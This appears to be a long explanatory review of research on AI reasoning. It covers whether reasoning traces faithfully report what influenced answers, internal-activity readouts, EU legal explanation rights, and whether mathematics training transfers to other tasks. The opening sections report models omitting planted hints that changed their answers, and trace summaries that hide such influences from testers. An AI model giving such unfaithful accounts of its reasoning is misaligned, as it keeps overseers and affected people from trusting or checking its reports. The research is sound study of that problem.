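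Researchers gave models six kinds of hint, including an appeal to authority, an answer key hidden in the question's formatting and a claim that someone had obtained the answer without permission. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation wasn't a sign of a faithful one.

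Reasoning models may still mention such influences more often than older models do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used a different set of hints and found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models, using 498 questions and his own versions of the six hints. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the cases where one of the five written hints had changed their answer. Rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found.

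This doesn't mean that DeepSeek-R1 had become more faithful. Young's hints were more explicit, so a model was more likely to mention them, and the model version may also have changed. The rate also depends on how the traces are marked. Young's main method had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the trace relied on the hint. A second method, which accepted certain keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. The two methods disagreed most about the hint from an expert, where the main method gave 53.9 percent and the second gave 97.3 percent. Traces that mention the professor but argue for the answer on other grounds would explain such a gap.

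Chance also affects the results, because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason. One hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to that answer 186 times. With the hint that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, there were 650 switches, and the models acknowledged the hint in only 35.5 percent of them. If 186 of those switches were also due to chance, and the models correctly left the hint out of their reasoning in those cases, the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50 percent. Asking each question several times with and without the hint would give a better estimate of that rate.

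Despite these problems, many traces in both studies left out something that had probably changed the answer. Even when a trace acknowledges the influence the researchers planted, the rest of it may not be faithful, because the test covers only that influence. In the study of ConceptARC grid puzzles, the models' stated rules usually matched the grids they produced, so a model may describe its method well on one task and fail to mention a hint on another.

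### What outsiders can't test without raw traces

Outsiders can't run these tests properly on the leading closed models, because they can see at most a summary of the trace. If the summary leaves out a hint, they can't tell whether the trace left it out too. Young's results suggest how misleading a summary could be. Searching only by keyword, he found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the traces but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93 percent of its traces and none of its answers. A final answer isn't a summary of the trace, but both are shorter than the trace and can omit the detail a tester is looking for.

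To measure the effect of each step, a tester needs even more access. They have to change a sentence in the original trace, make the model continue from there and see the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Developers can run all these tests themselves, and they could let independent auditors do so without making the traces public.

### Whether internal readouts could do better

If a trace leaves out what influenced an answer, researchers might find that influence in the model's internal activity. Brauer and colleagues built a program that reads candidate words and numbers from the activity at the dots and uses another language model to pick out the intermediate values. It found the right ones in 82 to 94 percent of cases. The readout was easy to check because each problem had known intermediate values, but nobody has such a list for an essay or a business decision.

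Anthropic described a more general method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers estimate, for every token in the model's vocabulary, which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later. They average this over a thousand texts to find patterns that have this effect in many contexts. The resulting tool, the Jacobian lens, turns the activity at any point into a list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to write.

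The lens can reveal calculations that don't appear in the text. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. As Claude wrote "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude named it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude said "Rugby".

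The researchers use the name J-space for the part of the model's activity that these patterns capture. They compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience, where a theory holds that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The J-space held only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the model's representation of a typical concept, but it had most of the effect on what the model reported. When the researchers swapped that part for a new concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest. Anthropic reports that with the J-space blocked, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its more complex abilities.

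This makes the J-space a promising place to look for reasoning that a trace leaves out, but the readout is also incomplete. When Claude had to continue a story set in the past, it used the right tense, yet the word "past" appeared in the readout only when Claude was asked when the story took place. In the other case, the model was using information that the lens didn't show. The lens also misses many concepts that take more than one token to write, and its readouts are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. Many automatic steps, such as recalling simple facts, don't involve the J-space.

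Another approach is to train models to describe themselves accurately. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the hint test. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and a copy of the model was then trained to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. On new questions, the trained copy was completely right 83.4 percent of the time. Without this training, the model was right 8.9 percent of the time and rarely predicted any change. A Llama model of similar size with the same training reached 58.1 percent, which suggests that the Qwen copy used information about itself that another model couldn't easily learn.

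The training used only one simple form of hint, and the original model answered immediately without writing a trace. The copy may also have learned which questions Qwen was unsure about rather than how the hint affected Qwen. Still, this method trains models to give explanations that match experimental results, while ordinary training rewards explanations that sound right. Li and colleagues warn that people should check such explanations against more rigorous tests when the stakes are high.

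### What the law requires of an explanation

A person refused a loan or a job may have a legal right to know why. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring or judging creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

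The EU Court of Justice set out a related right under the GDPR, the bloc's data protection law, in its February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation wouldn't be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

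Neither the Act nor the ruling deals with reasoning traces, but a fluent trace could easily fail to meet the requirements of either. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the trace for a rejected applicant covers their income and debts. The hint experiments show that the model's decision could have depended on something absent from the trace, such as the applicant's postcode. The trace would be clear, but it wouldn't describe the principles the model actually applied. It also couldn't show how much weight a loan officer gave to the model's recommendation, which is part of what Article 86 requires. A trace of several thousand words might not be understandable either.

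The ruling suggests another kind of explanation: telling people how different data would have changed the result. The bank could rerun the application with a higher income, then with a different postcode, and compare the decisions. It would need to run each version several times because a language model's answers can vary. Changing one fact at a time might also miss the combined effect of two facts. But if the bank found that €300 more in monthly income would have changed the decision, it could give the applicant an explanation it had tested, whether or not the trace mentioned income.

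## Whether narrow successes carry over to other tasks

If a model can reason in general, training that improves its mathematics should also help it with other reasoning tasks, such as planning a delivery or finding a bug in a program, an effect researchers call transfer. A model that had learned only methods for solving mathematics problems would get better at mathematics and little else.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on one subject and test whether it improves on others. Comparing one model's scores on different tests is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. A model that does well at both mathematics and programming may use the same ability for both, or its developer may have trained it heavily on each. The theorems that models have recently proved don't settle whether success in mathematics carries over to other subjects, because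 developers concentrate so much of their training on mathematics.

### Measuring transfer from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open reasoning models on three groups of tasks. The first was mathematics, the second was other reasoning, such as science questions, programming and planning, and the third was tasks that needed little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

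They also ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model, and 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer, and another to imitate a larger Qwen model's worked solutions to the same problems. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7 percent to 53.8 with reinforcement learning and to 49.8 with imitation. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the average rose from 45.7 percent to 53.2 with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1 with imitation.

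To put such results on one scale, the researchers defined a Transferability Index. It uses the relative gain on each test, averaged over a group of tests:

gain = average of (score after training − score before) / score before

index = 100 × (gain on the other group) / (gain on mathematics)

An index above zero means training on mathematics helped with the other group. The table shows the calculation for the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

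| Test | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 55.7% | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 38.0% | 309% |
| MATH500 | 60.4% | 87.8% | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9% | 33.8% | 21% |
| **Mathematics, average** | | | **176%** |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 182% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 1% |
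| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 14% |
| **Little reasoning, average** | | | **52%** |

Dividing 52 by 176 and multiplying by 100 gives an index of about 29. The copy that learned by imitation had an index of −41. Of the ready-made models that Huan and colleagues list, all nine trained by imitation had a negative index for tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one.

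The raw scores are a better guide than the index, which has two weaknesses. First, relative gains are largest where the starting score is low, so one test can dominate the average. Without CoQA, the index in the table would be about 5 instead of 29. Second, the index depends on how much the model improved at mathematics. A third copy, which imitated solutions the larger model had written without long reasoning, lost less than the other imitation copy on the tasks that need little reasoning, but its index was −250 because it had gained so little at mathematics.

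Even raw scores can mislead when the base model does very badly. On ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about planning, the base model scored 10.7 percent and the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 65.4. Guessing would usually give more than 10.7 percent, so the base model was probably failing to answer in the required form. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish with a clear answer, as with Qwen2.5 and the official chat format, rather than from transfer from mathematics to planning. The rise in programming, from 29.7 to 40.6 percent, is more convincing evidence of transfer because the base model could already do some of the tasks.

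### Why imitation and reinforcement learning differ

A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce text it might never have written itself, while reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful attempts more likely and so keeps it closer to its earlier behaviour. Huan and colleagues examined this by counting the tokens in each trained model's answer that the base model would have ranked differently. For a resignation email, the count was 14 with reinforcement learning and 158 with imitation. The imitation model had started to write "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which the task didn't call for.

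*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the kind of worked solution matters too. Mistral-7B scored 72.4 percent on GSM8K after training on short solutions mixed with general conversation, compared with 40.7 percent after training on conversation alone, but it did worse on six of eight general reasoning tests. Further pretraining on mathematical text, which exposes a model to far more varied material, improved another model on six of the eight.

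Training on long solutions gave better results. LIMO, a model with 32 billion parameters, was trained on only 817 mathematics examples with long, self-checking solutions. It scored 10.2 percent higher than its base model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.8 percent higher on LogiQA, a logic test. These gains are relative to the base model's scores, so the gains in percentage points are smaller. Huan and colleagues also found that LIMO improved at other reasoning tasks, though it did slightly worse on tasks that need little reasoning.

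So few examples can hardly have taught the model much logic or science. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMO's answers also became much longer on other subjects, and they think the training switched on a "long reasoning mode". The model may therefore have transferred a habit of working at length and checking, which let it make better use of abilities it already had. This kind of transfer is useful, but it is different from learning a new way to reason.

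### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have acquired new methods, or it may just find the right one more often among those it already had. Researchers test this by giving the model from before this training many attempts at each problem and checking whether it then solves as many as the trained model.

They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem and one is correct. If we pick five of the ten at random, the correct one is among them half the time, so pass@5 is 0.5. In general, if c of n solutions are correct,

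pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In the example, there are 252 ways to choose five solutions from ten, and 126 of them leave out the correct one.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them when both had many attempts. The table shows how this pattern developed as Qwen2.5-7B trained on competition problems, using scores on similar problems that were not part of the training.

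| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach but doesn't add new ones, and that the model's reasoning "remains bounded by that of its base model". Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts.

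The paper's results are a little less uniform than its conclusion. After training with each of six algorithms, pass@256 on MATH500 was higher than the base model's 96.2 percent, by at most 1.2 points. In a list of solved programming problems, the trained model also solved one that the base model did not. These exceptions are small compared with the gains at pass@1, and some may be due to chance.

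### Objections and opposing results

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that the base model had written at least one sound solution to most of them. But they could check only a few dozen problems this way.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another language model to judge each attempt's working, and counted an attempt as successful only if both the working and the answer were right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better after reinforcement learning at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The result depends on the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers checked some of its decisions by hand, but it may still favour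 a trained model's tidier working over a base model's.

They also offer a proof that rewarding only correct final answers improves the working. Suppose a model writes sound and flawed working equally often, and sound working leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed working 30 percent of the time. The model's average success rate is 60 percent. Sound working does better than this average, so training makes it more common and flawed working rarer. The argument assumes that sound working leads to more right answers than flawed working does. That assumption can't hold everywhere, because reinforcement learning made the traces of the maze models in the previous section less valid.

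In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why ordinary reinforcement learning may fail to extend what a model can solve. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. On the problems furthest beyond the model's current ability, every attempt fails, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing.

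Their remedy is to find the problems that a model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts, show it a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then return to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training can extend the range of problems a model solves. But the new ideas may have come from the stronger model's solutions, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding about imitation.

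Chess allows a cleaner test because researchers can control everything a model learns from. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human games, then on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The games, training puzzles and test puzzles shared no positions. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to choose correct moves it already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. For the larger models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) hardly changed.

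### An attempt to reconcile the results

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to explain why these studies disagree. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the mathematics problems from the study by Huan and colleagues. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A result on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence about what mathematics training does in general.

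The contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning also depended on the model. Imitation made Gemma worse on every task outside mathematics, but it harmed Qwen less consistently. The solutions used for imitation came from a larger Qwen model, so they were probably closer to what the smaller Qwen would have written. On GPQA, the Qwen copy trained by imitation beat the copies trained by reinforcement learning.

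With 1,024 attempts, the trained models usually solved fewer problems than the base models, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, mathematics training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34.0 to 51.0 percent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

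Cheng and colleagues propose that a model first selects a strategy and then carries it out, and that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often it selects each one. A made-up example shows how this could produce both kinds of result without the model learning a new strategy. Suppose only one strategy works on a problem, and the base model uses it in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average. The model then has a 64 percent chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. That chance rises to almost 100 percent if training makes the strategy ten times as common, and falls to about 10 percent if training makes it ten times as rare.

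The researchers looked for such shifts by comparing 16 answers from the base Qwen model with 16 from its trained version on each of 240 questions. A language model sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy not found in the base model's 16. On one programming question, the base model always compared pairs of items directly, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 answers.

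These strategies need not be new. A strategy that the base model uses once in 1,000 attempts would be missing from 16 samples about 98 percent of the time. No number of samples can show that a strategy is absent, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution. The dispute is therefore partly about degree. If training turns a method that worked once in a million attempts into one that works every other time, the model has gained a new ability for practical purposes, even though the solution was already possible.

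All these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models and trained them for much less time. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with reinforcement learning on a larger scale would eventually overtake its base model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that a short final stage of training can't supply basic skills that a model failed to learn earlier, and recommends mixing reasoning examples into pretraining from the start.

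### Small models and the "mirage" experiment

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), by Chengshuai Zhao, Zhen Tan and colleagues, makes a stronger negative claim. This team, which is not the one that measured the effect of reasoning steps, trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and another moves the letters along the string. Applying the first to BIRD gives OVEQ, and applying the second to OVEQ gives QOVE.

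Because the models had seen nothing else, the researchers knew exactly which tests were new to them. They tested the models on unfamiliar combinations of operations, longer or shorter strings, and altered prompt formats. The models were almost perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on new combinations and fell when the length or format changed. A little training on the new cases restored much of the lost accuracy. The researchers concluded that step-by-step reasoning reflects patterns in the training data and breaks down outside them.

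The experiment shows that a model can write convincing steps without a method that generalises, but it is much weaker evidence about large models. Training on only two operations on letters puts little pressure on a network to learn what operations in general have in common, whereas frontier models are trained on thousands of procedures in many formats. Some abilities also appear only at scale. *Physics of Language Models* reports that, with common training methods, even the ability to join two facts to answer a question begins to emerge only at about 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

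GPT-5.4 did well on disguised competition problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on obfuscated planning tasks, so large models don't always fail when a problem looks unfamiliar. But those changes left the underlying problems the same. The part of the mirage experiment that still matters for large models is its test on new combinations of known operations. That test is harder to run when nobody outside the company knows what the model was trained on.

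### Why scores on different tests rise together

Another approach is to look for a general ability in the scores of many models. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single underlying factor might explain most of the differences in their scores. Psychologists use the same method to study intelligence in people.

Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023). Three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, accounted for 82 percent of the variation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that one factor accounted for about 80 percent of the variation across standard benchmarks. The models in both studies are now old.

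A common factor may reflect something other than reasoning. Among children aged five to fifteen, those who read better also tend to run faster, because both abilities improve with age. Size and training effort could similarly raise language models' scores across different tasks. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the factor rose steadily with training computation. A company that spends more on computation can also afford better data and more practice on every popular benchmark, so scores could rise together even if each depended on a separate skill.

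Comparing models of the same size and training compute would remove some of this effect, but a training experiment is a more direct test. If one ability underlies many scores, improving it by training on mathematics should raise scores on other tasks too. The differences between Qwen and Gemma suggest that, at least for mid-sized models, the link between mathematics and other tasks is weak.

### Strong and weak results in one model

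Frontier models also have uneven results. GPT-6 Astra, using memory features that its developer supplied, scored 99.9 percent on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. In Epoch AI's test that month, a pre-release version solved only 2 of 68 open mathematical conjectures. The two scores can't be compared directly, because ordinary people can learn to play the games, while no one had solved the conjectures. A person who solved two of them would be an exceptional mathematician, so the low score doesn't show that Astra is worse at mathematics than at games.

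Comparisons within one test are easier to interpret. Astra's success rate varied widely between conjectures, but some may be much harder than others, and we can't measure their difficulty independently. Planning tests allow a better comparison because a classical planner's results give a separate measure of difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far more tasks about serving sandwiches than about exploring a planet, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved somewhat fewer of the sandwich tasks than the planet tasks. The test conditions were the same for both kinds of task, so Gemini's ability to plan from stated rules evidently depends on the kind of problem.

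This unevenness counts against the idea that one general skill determines all the results, but it doesn't rule out a general skill that works together with more specialised ones. People are uneven too. For example, a good chess player may be poor at planning a journey.

### What a decisive transfer test would hold fixed

A convincing test would start with two copies of a base model, such as Olmo, whose training data researchers can search. One copy would train on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The other would train for the same number of steps on a task with checkable answers that requires long responses but little reasoning, such as copying and sorting long lists. If the mathematics copy did better on other tasks, more training or a habit of writing at length could not alone explain the difference.

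Before testing, both copies would practise the answer format of every target test on trivial questions, to avoid the problem with ACPBench, where a base model appeared to have almost no ability. The copies would also have the same prompt, tools and token limit. Researchers would remove exact duplicates, paraphrases and equivalents of the target tasks from the training data, because semantic duplicates raised Olmo's scores even on test items without duplicates.

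Before training, the researchers should choose target tasks that range from similar to the training tasks to very different from them. Algebra word problems would be the most similar, logic puzzles less so, and the Blocksworld problems with altered rules the least. For each task, the researchers would report both pass@1 and pass@k for a large k, and have someone check a sample of the working. They would repeat the experiment with at least one other family of models, because Qwen and Gemma responded so differently to the same problems.

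If the mathematics copy outperformed the control even on distant tasks, in more than one family, that would be strong evidence that it had learned something general. If its lead disappeared beyond algebra, the training had probably taught it methods specific to mathematics. If it led at pass@1 but not after many attempts, that would suggest the training had made the model more reliable without extending what it could solve.
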